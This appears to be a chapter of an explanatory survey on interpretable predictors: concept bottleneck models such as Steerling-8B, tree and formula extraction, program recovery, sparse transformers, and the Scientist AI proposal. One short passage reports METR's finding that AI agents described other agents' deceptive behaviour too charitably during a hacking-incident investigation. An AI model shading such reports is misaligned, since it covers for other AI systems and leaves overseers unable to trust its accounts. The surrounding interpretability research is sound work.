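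A named concept can carry information that its name doesn't describe. The labels for fluid are yes or no, but φ produces decimals. If older patients have heart failure more often, training may lead φ to give 0.95 to older patients with fluid and 0.85 to younger ones. The diagnosis then depends on age through a variable called "fluid". Mahinpei and colleagues described this problem, called *concept leakage*, in 2021. Designers can reduce it by training φ on the concept labels alone, so that the prediction loss never affects φ.

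Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, give the example of a variable named "sports" that also carries information about gender. Its measured contribution correctly predicts what will happen if someone changes the variable, but an explanation that calls it "sports" can still be worded wrongly, because the name covers only part of what the variable contains.

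A side channel leaks in a different way. If z also records the fluid, the alarm may continue even after the radiologist sets "fluid" to 0. CB-LLM, a 2025 concept bottleneck for language models, uses adversarial training to remove information about the concepts from its side channel. One network learns to recover the concepts from z, while the main model learns to prevent this.

### Where 33,732 names came from

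Madsen and colleagues work at Guide Labs, which released the weights of their model, Steerling-8B, in February 2026. It writes by filling in masked tokens in blocks of 64, and can fill the positions within a block in any order. Its training text runs to more than a trillion tokens, far too many for people to label, so the researchers built an automatic system called Atlas:

1. A language model, Mistral Small, read 44 million short passages and wrote about 500 million tags for them, such as "missing dog".
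2. A clustering program sorted the 14 million distinct tags into 80,000 groups. Mistral Small rated how well each group held together, and the researchers discarded about 17,000.
3. Mistral Small named the remaining groups. The researchers merged near-duplicates, which left more than 33,000 concepts.
4. A smaller model learned to assign concepts to passages, and then labelled all 11 billion passages in the training text.

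The final labels are fairly rough. Mistral Small also judged their quality, on a scale where 1 means a concept is absent, 2 weakly present and 5 central. The smaller model's labels averaged 2.94, compared with 3.50 for concepts that came directly from the tags. In small samples, human raters scored tags and concepts about 0.4 points higher than Mistral Small did.

The researchers also tested the names on people. For each of 100 concepts, they showed annotators, nine in all, the words most typical of its passages. The annotators recognised a clear concept in 55% of responses and found the words incoherent or noisy in 17%. For 34 of the concepts, annotators then rated possible names without knowing their source. Atlas's names scored 3.98 out of 5, names written by other annotators scored 3.50, and the names of similar but different concepts scored 2.72 or less. Mistral Small is evidently good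 at naming a group of related words. The study can't show that the trained model's variables match those names, because the words came from labelled passages, not the model.

### Splitting a score exactly

Steerling's transformer, the 32-layer network that does most of the work, turns the text into a vector h for each position. An ordinary language model passes h straight to its output layer, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. Steerling's *concept module* sits between the two and writes the vector as a sum:

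h̄ = k̂ + û + ε

The first part, k̂, comes from the 33,732 named concepts. For each concept, the module computes an activation from 0 to 1 using h, then multiplies the concept's fixed vector by that activation. The second part, û, comes in the same way from 101,196 unnamed concepts that the model forms during training. The residual is what remains, ε = h − k̂ − û. To keep explanations short, the final model uses only the 32 strongest named concepts and the 128 strongest unnamed ones at each position.

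The output layer only multiplies and adds, so the score of each possible token y splits in the same way:

score(y) = Σ kᵢ (Kᵢ · W_y) + Σ uⱼ (Uⱼ · W_y) + ε · W_y

Here kᵢ is the activation of named concept i and Kᵢ is its vector, uⱼ and Uⱼ are the activation and vector of unnamed concept j, and W_y is the output layer's vector for y.

The table gives an invented example with only three concepts. The text so far is "The landlord sent an eviction", and the model is choosing between "notice" and "letter".

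| Part | Activation | Added to "notice" | Added to "letter" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named: tenancy law | 0.9 | 0.9 × 2.0 = 1.8 | 0.9 × 1.0 = 0.9 |
| Named: formal tone | 0.4 | 0.4 × 1.0 = 0.4 | 0.4 × 1.0 = 0.4 |
| Unnamed concept | 0.8 | 0.8 × 5.0 = 4.0 | 0.8 × 3.0 = 2.4 |
| Residual | | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Total score | | 7.0 | 5.0 |

The model converts scores to probabilities by taking exponentials, so a lead of 2.0 makes "notice" e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as "letter". Formal tone adds 0.4 to both scores, so it has no effect on the choice between them. A concept can therefore rank near the top of a list of contributions without explaining why the model prefers one word to another. If someone sets tenancy law to 0 and changes nothing else, the scores become 5.2 and 4.1, and "notice" is only about three times as likely as "letter".

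This arithmetic is exact, but that proves little, because the residual is defined as the remainder. The three parts would add up to h even if the concept activations were random numbers. Unless someone edits the concepts, the output layer receives the same vector it would receive without the module, so removing the module would change no output. An edit has an effect only if the residual, ε, keeps its old value. If the module recalculated ε after someone set tenancy law to 0, the new residual would cancel the edit and the score would return to 7.0.

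Steerling therefore passes the clerk's test from the scorecard only in part. Its claim to be a single-model design rests on training, which is supposed to make the concepts carry the prediction. Besides the usual language loss, the researchers used four kinds of pressure:

- A concept loss compares the activations with Atlas's labels. A label applies to a whole passage, so the loss uses the chance that the concept appears at least once, 1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)… over the masked tokens. Activations of 0.5, 0.2 and 0 give 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6.
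- A reconstruction loss trains the unnamed concepts to reproduce whatever part of h the named ones miss.
- An independence loss penalises correlation between the named and unnamed parts, to stop the side channel from duplicating the concepts.
- Random deletion of the residual during training, at a rate that eventually reached 30%, discourages the model from relying on it.

In the forum post *simulus shortform*, simulus objects that training activations to match labels could make a model look interpretable even though the concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) reports evidence against the extreme version of this worry. Deleting the residual from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks, so the named and unnamed concepts together contain most of what the output layer needs.

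### How much of the prediction has a name

Madsen and colleagues measure *concept contribution* for each prediction as

(|named| + |unnamed|) / (|named| + |unnamed| + |residual|)

where each term is that part's total contribution to the score. For "notice", this is (2.2 + 4.0) / 7.0 = 89%. Steerling's average is 87.6%, or 89.3% after further training to follow instructions. But the formula counts unnamed concepts as a success. In the example, concepts with names supply only 2.2 of the 7.0 points, or 31%.

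The named share may be even smaller for Steerling itself. In *Can You See What's Inside?*, an engineer's account of running the released model, Morishige (2026) found that named concepts made up 7% to 18% of the contribution for each token of "Python is a popular programming language". This result covers only one sentence, and Morishige doesn't define the measure, so the figures may not be comparable with the company's. If they are typical, most of the 87.6% comes from unnamed variables.

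The strongest named concept for "popular" was associated with the words "popular" and "famous". The strongest for "Python" was associated with programming terms such as "TypeInfo".

People can try to name the other variables later. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) identifies unnamed concepts for British spelling, typing errors and the word "you" in six languages. These descriptions were added after training, so they need the same checks as descriptions of features in any other network.

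A strict bottleneck would at least remove the residual. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025), an earlier Guide Labs post, described a design without a residual and reported that models learned almost equally well with and without the concept module. But in a 1.5-billion-parameter trial in the later report, training without the residual reduced accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending for a short text, from about 36% to 31%. Guessing scores 25%, so the model lost nearly half of its lead over chance, and the researchers kept the residual.

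### Does the cost grow with size?

To measure the cost of the concept module, Madsen and colleagues trained four families of models: ordinary left-to-right models and models that fill in masked tokens, each with and without the module. For each family they chose four budgets of computing power and trained several sizes of model within each. They then fitted

lowest loss = a · C^α

where C is the amount of computation. A more negative α means that the loss falls faster as models grow.

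| Type of model | α without concepts | α with concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | −0.060 | −0.070 |
| Masked tokens | −0.053 | −0.072 |

With ten times more computation, the loss of left-to-right models fell by 13% without the module and 15% with it, so the module's penalty shrank over this range. The researchers don't expect it to keep shrinking, because their smallest models exaggerate the trend. All sizes used the same list of concepts, so the module made up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest model and about 4% in Steerling. The researchers conclude that interpretability carries a small, fixed penalty.

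That conclusion is reasonable for the models they compared, but less certain for larger ones. They say the study covers three orders of magnitude of compute, but the budgets they list for the four families range from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3.1 × 10²⁰ operations, a factor of about 50. Steerling took roughly 250 times as much computation as the largest of these, and the study compares it with other organisations' models instead of an otherwise identical model without the module.

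The researchers used the small models to predict that Steerling's loss would be 2.61. It was 2.72, which means Steerling gave correct tokens about 10% less probability than expected. This shows that models with concepts scale fairly predictably, but not how much better an eight-billion-parameter model would have been without concepts. Guide Labs released code for running Steerling but not for training it, so outsiders can't easily make that comparison.

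### Do the concepts become clearer?

The same report also claims, more surprisingly, that larger models are easier to understand. Across the small models, all four of its measures improved with more computation: concept loss, independence, concept contribution, and *alignment*, a language model's rating of how well the words a concept promotes match its name.

Steerling's concept loss of 0.002 is weak evidence that the model detects concepts well, because the loss averages over 33,732 concepts, nearly all of them absent from any one passage. Atlas assigned about eight concepts per passage of held-out text, so a model that ignored the text and gave every concept the same probability, 8 in 33,732, would score about 0.0023. The company's AUC of 96.2% for detecting named concepts in text is better evidence. The earlier post found that this kind of detection stayed flat as models grew.

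Steerling also did slightly worse than forecasts based on the small models on concept contribution (87.6% instead of 91.5%) and alignment (3.77 out of 5 instead of 3.87). Correlation between the named and unnamed parts was 1.55 on the report's scale, where lower is better. That was between the forecasts from two fitted curves, 0.62 and 2.16. The figure rose to 2.86 after training on instructions.

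One of the smaller trials shows how easily a concept can stop matching its name. For part of the training, the researchers gave the output layer the correct concept labels instead of the model's own activations. When they kept doing this half the time, alignment rose to about 3.7. When they phased it out, alignment stalled near 2.6, but the model predicted text just as well. The language loss therefore doesn't keep variables matched to their names, and a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed this. In Steerling's last stage of pretraining, the researchers phased the labels out completely and alignment held at 3.77, so training with labels for long enough may be sufficient to keep the concepts aligned without them.

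### Steerling against other models

Madsen and colleagues compare Steerling with six open models of similar size, trained with 2 to 16 times more computation. The table shows four of the seven tests. WinoGrande contains questions about what a pronoun refers to, MMLU exam questions from many subjects, and GSM8K grade-school maths problems.

| Model | HellaSwag | WinoGrande | MMLU | GSM8K | Average of all seven |
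|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 70.3 | 64.2 | 46.4 | 44.4 | 51.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 76.0 | 72.5 | 45.9 | 13.1 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 75.4 | 70.5 | 48.2 | 17.4 | 49.3 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 79.1 | 77.3 | 65.4 | 48.7 | 60.0 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 81.2 | 72.3 | 64.3 | 46.4 | 60.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 70.5 | 74.8 | 65.9 | 70.3 | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 83.8 | 77.2 | 63.7 | 67.5 | 67.3 |

The six other models average 57.8, so Steerling is about 6 points, or 11%, behind. The report rounds this to "approximately 10%". Steerling beats LLaMA2 and DeepSeek on average, but both would be ahead without GSM8K. Its GSM8K score rose from 14.0 to 44.4 in a final stage of training to which the researchers had added maths. Steerling comes last on HellaSwag and WinoGrande.

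The gap is much wider after instruction training. Steerling averages 33.6 on six tests, 26% below the 45.4 average of the five models it is compared with. On GSM8K, it scores 49.2, while LLaDA and LLaMA3 both score above 78.

The models also differ in data and computation, so these gaps don't show how much the concepts themselves reduce performance. The researchers attribute some of Steerling's weaknesses to other choices. For example, they masked too many tokens late in training, and the MMLU score fell by about a quarter from its peak. For a lender or hospital choosing among these models, the whole gap would still matter, whatever its cause. All of the models are small and old by late-2026 standards, so the comparison can't show whether an interpretable model could compete with the leading ones.

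### Turning a concept up or down

Morishige tried a correction like the radiologist's on a language model, Steerling. The model continued the opening "When renting an apartment, the most important thing to consider is" with location and nearby schools. When Morishige increased the weight of the concept for tenant and landlord law, it wrote about paying rent on time and eviction instead. At a weight of 3 or more, the text degenerated into repetition.

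Madsen and colleagues tested this *steering* on 72 random concepts. They added a concept's vector to the transformer's later layers. A language model then gave the resulting text two scores from 0 to 2, one for how strongly the concept appeared and one for how well the text read. The last column is the harmonic mean of the two scores, which is low if either is low.

| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
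|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering, before extra training | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering, after extra training | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Steering expressed the concept more strongly than prompting did, but it produced worse text. Before the extra training, about a third of the concepts never became active in the concept module, no matter how strongly the researchers added the concepts' vectors. So a named variable that affects the final score does not necessarily work as a control throughout the model. The researchers had to train that ability separately, on text that marked which tokens expressed which concept.

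*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) gives a reason to expect such trouble. In experiments on common language models, adding a single vector steered the model towards four different tasks, depending only on the vector's length. When two vectors that each steered towards one task were added together, they steered towards an unrelated task. Hewitt didn't test Steerling, whose last step is additive. But steering acts on earlier layers, and the computation between those layers and the concept module is as non-linear as in any other transformer.

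### What happens before the concepts

Most of what remains unexplained happens in those layers. The split shows that "tenancy law" raised the score of "notice", but not how 32 layers produced an activation of 0.9. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim the whole model is understandable.

They also acknowledge that their concepts mostly describe a text's topic, which rarely explains why the model gave a particular answer. If Steerling were asked whether a tenant must leave, the concept "tenancy law" might contribute to every word of the answer, whether it was right or wrong. The user would learn which subject the model had recognised, but not which rule it had applied or whether it had misread the lease.

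Steerling offers two further kinds of explanation, both with limits. The first uses Integrated Gradients to score the words of a prompt, comparing each word with a mask. The mask is a better reference point than an arbitrary blank because the model has learned to treat it as missing information. But the method also uses vectors partway between the mask and the word, which did not appear in the model's training, and Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem still limits what the scores can reveal.

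Steerling also links its output to training passages. The release announcement said it could trace text to the training data that "drove the output", but the technical report claims only that the passages are similar, not that they influenced the answer.

Other designs make different choices about names. CB-LLM's concepts are few and specific to a task, such as "sport" or "business" for sorting news, which makes them easier to check but useless for general text. The Backpack language model of 2023 needs no labels. It gives each word in its vocabulary several fixed *sense vectors*, which can capture different meanings, so that "bank" might have one for money and one for rivers. To predict the next word, it adds up the sense vectors of the words so far:

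output = Σ αᵢ(x) · vᵢ

The weights αᵢ are never negative, and the output layer turns the sum into scores. Anyone can therefore calculate each sense's contribution, and changing a sense vector changes the word's effect everywhere. But people have to work out after training what each vector means, and an ordinary transformer still computes the weights. A reader could see that the money sense of "bank" contributed heavily to the prediction of the next word without learning why the model gave it more weight than the river sense.

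## Predictors that can be written out as rules, formulas or programs

Most of Steerling's computation remains unreadable. Some researchers try to write out the whole predictor, so that a person could reproduce every prediction by hand. They can train a network and extract a symbolic version of what it learned, or search directly for rules or a program.

The extracted rules are only a surrogate for the network unless a lender discards it and applies the rules instead. The rules then explain every decision exactly, though the decisions may be less accurate.

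### Growing a decision tree from a network's answers

Craven and Shavlik published TREPAN, a method for turning a trained network into a decision tree, in 1996. Ordinary tree-growing programs run short of data, because every split divides the records and few reach the lower branches. TREPAN gets around this by querying the network, as *X-TREPAN* (2015) describes:

1. Label the training records with the network's answers and start with a single leaf.
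2. Find the leaf whose split would most increase the tree's agreement with the network.
3. If too few records reach that leaf, create artificial ones and ask the network to label them. With a minimum of 1,000 and only 40 real records, TREPAN makes 960 queries.
4. Split the leaf with the question that best separates the network's answers, then return to step 2.

According to *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (2020), splits in a TREPAN tree test whether at least M of N conditions hold. For example, a split might test whether an applicant meets at least two of these three conditions: a loan over 36 months, a low checking balance, and no good credit history. A tree that tests one condition at a time needs five splits to express the same rule.

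TREPAC, a recent descendant described in *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024), extracts trees from classifiers built on the language model BERT. It uses learning theory to estimate how many examples and splits it needs to produce a tree that is "probably approximately correct", meaning that, with high probability, the tree disagrees with the network on only a small share of inputs. The guarantee still covers only output agreement, not faithfulness.

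### Reading a formula from a network

TREPAN never looks inside the network. A Kolmogorov-Arnold network (KAN) has internal parts that people can plot. In an ordinary network, each connection multiplies its input by a weight. In a KAN, each connection applies its own learned curve φ, and each unit adds up the results:

yⱼ = Σ φⱼᵢ(xᵢ)

*KAN* (2024), the paper that introduced these networks, shows how a user could recover the formula exp(sin(πx) + y²) from data:

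1. Train a KAN with two inputs, five hidden units and one output, with a penalty that discourages active connections.
2. Remove the four hidden units that turn out to be useless. Three curves remain, and they look like a sine, a parabola and an exponential.
3. Replace each curve with c · f(ax + b) + d, where f is the function it resembles.
4. Train only the numbers a, b, c and d.

The error then fell to the limit of the computer's precision, and the software printed 1.0e^(1.0y² + 1.0 sin(3.14x)). A wrong formula would almost certainly have left a larger error. But this check works only because the data contained no noise. With real measurements, even the correct formula leaves some error.

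An extracted structure can also be simpler than expected. Under relativity, two velocities u and v, expressed as fractions of the speed of light, combine to (u + v)/(1 + uv). The researchers thought a KAN would need five layers to represent this formula, but the trained network used two. They recognised its method as the "rapidity" trick from physics, which applies one curve to each velocity, adds the results, and applies another curve to the sum.

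On 27 physics equations, KANs and ordinary networks were about equally accurate on average. The comparison used KANs whose curves had not yet been replaced with named functions, and that replacement is the fragile step. For example, cos x and 1 − x²/2 differ by less than 0.003 between −0.5 and 0.5, so a program given only that part of the curve could choose either, but at x = 3 they give −0.99 and −3.5.

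Sovrano, Losavio and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Symbolic Regression for Robustness-Improved Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, tested ways to replace a network's learned curves with known functions, using ten physics equations and 25 candidate functions. The standard method matches each curve separately, and small changes to the random seed or the network's size often changed the resulting formula. Their alternative tries each candidate inside the full network, retrains briefly, and keeps the one with the lowest overall error. For Newton's law of gravitation, this reduced the median squared error from 0.099 to 0.00025. Versions of the method had the lowest median error on seven of the ten equations. The method is slow because trying 25 candidates for 100 training steps each takes 2,500 steps per curve. The scores measure prediction error, so they don't show how often the method found the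 true formula.

In their survey of interpretable language models, Gao and colleagues cite evidence that KANs often train slowly and unstably and fall behind ordinary networks as the model or the number of inputs grows.

### Recovering a program for binary addition

Many procedures work through a list one item at a time, which a single formula describes poorly. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, built a system called MIPS that recovers short Python programs from recurrent networks. Such a network reads one item x at a time and keeps a list of numbers h, its hidden state, as a memory:

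hᵢ = f(hᵢ₋₁, xᵢ) and yᵢ = g(hᵢ)

For binary addition, the network receives one digit from each number at every step, starting with the lowest. MIPS worked as follows:

1. It searched for a very small network that added perfectly on the test data, and simplified the weights without changing the outputs.
2. It recorded about 10,000 hidden states. They formed four tight clusters, as many as two bits can distinguish.
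3. It tried all 24 ways of labelling the clusters 00, 01, 10 and 11, and kept the labelling that gave the shortest program.
4. It tabulated how each state and input led to the next state, then looked for the shortest formulas that fitted the table.

The two bits turned out to be the output digit and the carry. Both depend only on the sum of the old carry and the two input digits:

| Old carry + two input digits | Output digit | New carry |
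|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |

MIPS wrote the carry rule for binary addition as `b+c+d>1`, where b is the old carry and c and d are the input digits. For 3 + 3, or 011 + 011, the right column is 1 + 1 + 0 = 2, which gives the digit 0 and a carry of 1. The middle column is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, which gives the digit 1 and a carry of 1. The left column is 0 + 0 + 1 = 1, which gives the digit 1, so the answer is 110, or 6.

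The researchers then used Dafny, a program verification tool, to prove that this program adds any binary numbers correctly, not just those in the test set. Testing the original network could not have proved this.

MIPS recovered perfectly accurate programs for 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model from OpenAI, solved 30 when given examples of the inputs and outputs, but it failed on 13 of the tasks that MIPS solved. The researchers had kept only tasks that their networks learned perfectly, so MIPS failed on nearly half of the tasks that a network had learned. It recovered addition in base 2 but not in any base from 3 to 7. In some of the failures, noise in the hidden states put wrong entries in the table. In others, the network stored a continuous quantity, which MIPS can't turn into bits or whole numbers.

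Even a correct program can be hard to follow. Without its simplification steps, MIPS produced a program for summing the last five numbers that used five interlocking variables and constants such as 190, 472 and 483. With those steps, the program stored the last five numbers and added them up.

### Transformers with most of their weights set to zero

Recurrent networks this small differ greatly from modern language models, which are transformers. At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) made small transformers easier to read in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained the models on Python code and, within every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each unit had only a few connections to trace.

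In each of 20 test tasks, the models chose between two ways of continuing a piece of code, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, a pruning program froze as many units as possible at their average activity while keeping the loss at 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. The remaining units and their connections form the *circuit* for that task.

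The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well. Freezing a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact severely damaged performance, so the model depended on those units.

The quotation-mark circuit has 12 units and nine connections. One unit detects an opening quotation mark, and another detects whether it is single or double. At the end of the string, the model uses the first unit's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's signal to choose the matching closing mark.

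Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It measures nesting by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far. Suppose the model writes two brackets when the average is above 0.15. A nested list with two open brackets among 10 tokens has an average of 0.2, so the model closes it correctly. If the same list grows to 40 tokens, the average drops to 0.05 and the model writes only one bracket. The researchers predicted this kind of mistake from the circuit and then observed it, even in dense models of similar ability, which is good evidence for their description.

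Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation than dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. At a fixed total size, setting more weights to zero made the circuits smaller but the model worse. Adding weights while keeping the number of nonzero ones fixed made the circuits smaller and the model better. But the researchers have struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they consider the method infeasible for the most capable models.

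The researchers worked out only three circuits by hand, taking about a day for each, so most of what these models do remains undescribed. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) gives some reason to expect further progress, reporting that a substantial share of the nonzero weights can be explained one at a time, far more than in dense models.

The OpenAI team also trained linear maps to translate between the activations of a sparse model and an existing dense one. Changing the sparse model's quotation-mark signal then made the dense model much more likely to write the other mark. This is again the decoupled design, with the sparse model explaining the dense one. The team has only preliminary results so far.

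### Letting a language model write the predictor

Searching directly for a program avoids the extraction problem, but there are far too many programs to try them all. With an alphabet of 128 characters, there are about 10²¹ strings of ten characters. A language model can narrow the search because it has been trained on a great deal of code and can predict which programs are plausible.

Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, use a procedure called LLM-PV. They show a language model 100 labelled examples and ask it for up to five Python programs that reproduce the labels. They run every program on another 100 examples and keep the one with the fewest mistakes. That program then makes predictions without the language model.

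It therefore "need not be trusted as a predictor", as they put it. Suppose at least one of k programs has a true error rate of at most ε. Then with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the chosen program's true error rate is at most

ε + 2 √( ln(4k/δ) / 2m )

where m is the number of examples used to choose. This holds however the language model came up with the programs, as long as it never saw those examples. With five programs, 100 examples and δ = 0.05, the second term is about 35 percentage points, too loose to be useful. With 10,000 examples it is 3.5 points. Singhal and colleagues measured their final accuracies on a separate set of 10,000.

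A test of this kind covers only cases like those in the test set, but a reader can also inspect the program for conditions the test would miss. LIME and SHAP did not detect the use of race in classifiers designed to conceal it, but someone reading ten lines of code would have seen it.

Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026) mention a practical case in *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*. The evaluation organisation METR was investigating a hacking incident involving AI agents and needed to classify the agents' messages. Its researchers had AI agents help write simple text-matching patterns for this. The agents helping them could have classified the messages themselves, but METR had found that AI agents could describe other agents' deceptive behaviour too charitably.

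Kumar and colleagues' own system, CLIPPER, builds a predictor one rule at a time:

1. Draw up to 100 training examples, favouring those that the existing rules handle badly.
2. Ask a language model for one rule, written as a short Python function.
3. Run the rule on all the training data. Let p be the weight of the positive cases it matches and q the weight of the negative ones. The rule receives the score α = ½ ln(p/q), with a small correction to avoid dividing by zero.
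4. Give more weight to the cases that the rule gets wrong, and repeat.

To classify a new case, CLIPPER adds the scores of all matching rules to a starting value and checks whether the total is positive. For example, a rule with p = 0.30 and q = 0.05 scores ½ ln 6 ≈ 0.9. If the starting value is −0.6 and no other rule matches, the total is 0.3 and the prediction is yes. Only the matching rules affect the result, so they explain it completely. The typical rule set had 4.5 to 13.5 rules, depending on the version and the amount of training data.

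On seven tabular datasets, a version of CLIPPER that also received summary statistics made fewer errors than every established rule learner in the study except SLIPPER, a program from 1999, which did better with 2,000 training examples. CLIPPER's success comes partly from the language model's prior knowledge. When the researchers replaced the names of features and values with meaningless codes, the error rate rose from 22.7% to 23.8%.

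### Accuracy against black boxes

Kumar and colleagues compared CLIPPER only with other interpretable models and with coding agents. Singhal and colleagues included black boxes, on five tabular datasets.

| Dataset | LLM-PV | TabPFN | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 75.8% | 77.7% | 71.4% |
| Mushrooms | 72.2% | 69.9% | 66.1% |
| Diabetes indicators | 71.1% | 72.1% | 68.6% |
| Pulsar signals | 92.3% | 93.1% | 91.4% |
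| Chess endgames | 92.3% | 93.1% | 93.1% |

The written programs average 80.7% across five datasets, half a point below TabPFN and more than two points above XGBoost. Five datasets are too few to be conclusive, but on these the readable programs did not perform much worse than either model.

The programs were much more accurate than the other models on tasks with an exact underlying rule. Singhal and colleagues set 13 such tasks with inputs of length 100, such as recognising palindromes or prime numbers. When GPT-5 could run code while searching, LLM-PV found perfectly accurate programs for ten of them. XGBoost and TabPFN scored between 48% and 84% on all 13, where guessing scores 50%. Neural networks still did poorly with more data. In one task, the answer depended on whether ten unknown bits out of 100 contained an odd number of ones. A small transformer learned 100,000 examples perfectly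 but got only 50.7% of new cases right.

These tasks suit programs because each label follows from a procedure that fits in a few lines. But no method did much better than guessing when the label came from a cryptographic code. GPT-5 wrote a perfect program for only one of the 13 tasks when it could not run code.

In *Agentic-imodels*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) had coding agents invent new kinds of readable model for predicting numbers from tables. The researchers ranked 483 models on 65 datasets and scaled each model's average rank so that 0 is best and 1 is worst. One of the new models scored 0.19, close to TabPFN's 0.16. The agents had used the same 65 datasets to improve their designs, which favours the new models, though the researchers report that the gains carried over to other datasets.

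Images, text and chess positions are harder because a single pixel or square means little by itself. In *Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models*, Poesia and Sampaio (2025) had language models write up to 1,000 small functions per task. Each function turns an input into one number, such as the total value of the chess pieces on each side. In their design, called LeaPR, a random forest combines these numbers. The table shows the best LeaPR model for each task.

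| Task | LeaPR | Best neural baseline | Random forest on raw input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a top chess program's move | 33.5% | 58.5% | 14.5% |
| Handwritten digits | 96.9% | 98.8% | 95.6% |
| Pictures of clothing | 88.5% | 90.9% | 88.3% |
| Detecting AI-written text (F1) | 98.8 | 99.0 | not tested |

The chess network learned from 500 million positions and LeaPR from 200,000. With 50 million positions, a network of the same design scored only 30.3%. But more data improves the network and hardly helps LeaPR. On the two image tasks, the written functions added only 1.3 and 0.2 points to the score of a forest using raw pixels, so LeaPR's high scores there are little evidence of the functions' value.

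### How much text can a person read?

LeaPR models contain up to 50,000 lines of code, not counting the 500 trees that combine the results. At ten seconds a line, reading the code would take about 139 hours. Although the code is readable, Poesia and Sampaio used SHAP, a tool that others use to explain black-box models, to find out which functions mattered.

The written functions still helped explain mistakes, because each came with an English description. A LeaPR model that classified birds as land birds or water birds was 100% accurate for land birds photographed on land, but only 84% accurate for land birds photographed on water. In one of its mistakes, two of the three functions with the highest SHAP scores checked for vegetation, which showed that the model was using the background.

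Singh and colleagues measure readability without human readers. Their score is the share of questions about a model, such as what it predicts for a given input, that GPT-4o answers correctly from the model's printed text. Their best-ranked design scored 0.71 and TabPFN scored 0.17. The score is useful for AI agents that analyse data, but it doesn't measure whether a refused applicant could follow the text.

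Nobody has written out a general language model as rules, formulas or a program. The largest piece of a transformer described here is a circuit for a single choice in Python code. The OpenAI researchers expect circuits for complex behaviour in more capable models to be extremely large, and think people may need automated tools to understand them. They also acknowledge that such models may work in ways that can't be described simply.

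A language model can still write out part of what it knows for one narrow task. On five sets of messages and reviews, CLIPPER's rules had an error rate of 16.4% with 750 training examples, compared with 26.0% for SLIPPER using the same kinds of conditions. Kumar and colleagues attribute the difference to the model's knowledge of language. They didn't ask the same model to classify the texts directly, so the study can't show how much accuracy was lost in turning that knowledge into rules.

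## Predictors whose hypotheses are sentences: the Scientist AI proposal

Rules and programs suit narrow tasks, but people state most of what they know in ordinary sentences. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, wants to build a predictor whose hypotheses are such sentences. It would give each sentence a probability and compute its answers from those probabilities. He founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to develop the idea under the name *Scientist AI*.

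### A small world model and a large inference machine

In *Scaling in the service of reasoning & model-based ML*, Bengio and Hu divide reasoning into knowledge and inference. A *world model* holds the knowledge, and an *inference machine* uses it to find answers. In the board game Go, the world model is a few simple rules, but playing like a champion takes a very large neural network.

The world model should also be compact, because a large network can fit a limited set of observations in many wrong ways. The inference machine can be as large as computing resources allow, because its designers can train it on an unlimited supply of questions and check its answers against the world model. A language model does both jobs with one network. Bengio and Hu argued that this can leave it with an overcomplicated picture of the world, and doubted that larger models would become reliable. Language models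 have since become far better at reasoning without this split, which weakens the accuracy argument for the split but not the readability argument.

The inference machine needs the world model to reach its answer, so the hypotheses it uses can also serve as the explanation. By the clerk's test from the scorecard, this is a single-model design even though it has two parts. The split alone doesn't make the hypotheses readable, and Bengio and Hu allow the world model to be a neural network. LawZero's design adds the requirement that the hypotheses be sentences.

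### From raw text to a probability

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out the design:

1. **Sort the text.** An automatic process rewrites every record in one of two forms. Direct measurements, program outputs and proven statements become *factual observations*. Nearly everything else becomes a *communication act*, which records who said something, where and when. A web page about the flat Earth turns into "the Flat Earth Society FAQ stated in 2025 that…", which is true even though the claim is false.
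2. **Add what nobody observed.** Whenever someone claims X, the system must include "X is true" among its *latent variables*, which are quantities it has to infer. Other latent variables might concern the speaker's motives.
3. **Propose an explanation.** A component called the Explainer selects a few latent statements that bear on the question.
4. **Assign probabilities.** A neural network called the Predictor estimates how likely those statements are, and how likely the answer is if they are true. The system averages over several sets of statements.

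Write x for the context, y for the statement in question and z for one way of marking the latent statements true or false. The average approximates

Q(y | x) = Σ Q(z | x) · Q(y | x, z)

where Q stands for the Predictor's estimates and the sum runs over every z. Training pushes Q towards the *Bayesian posterior*, the probability that follows from combining a starting assumption with all the sorted data. The starting assumption favours hypotheses with short descriptions.

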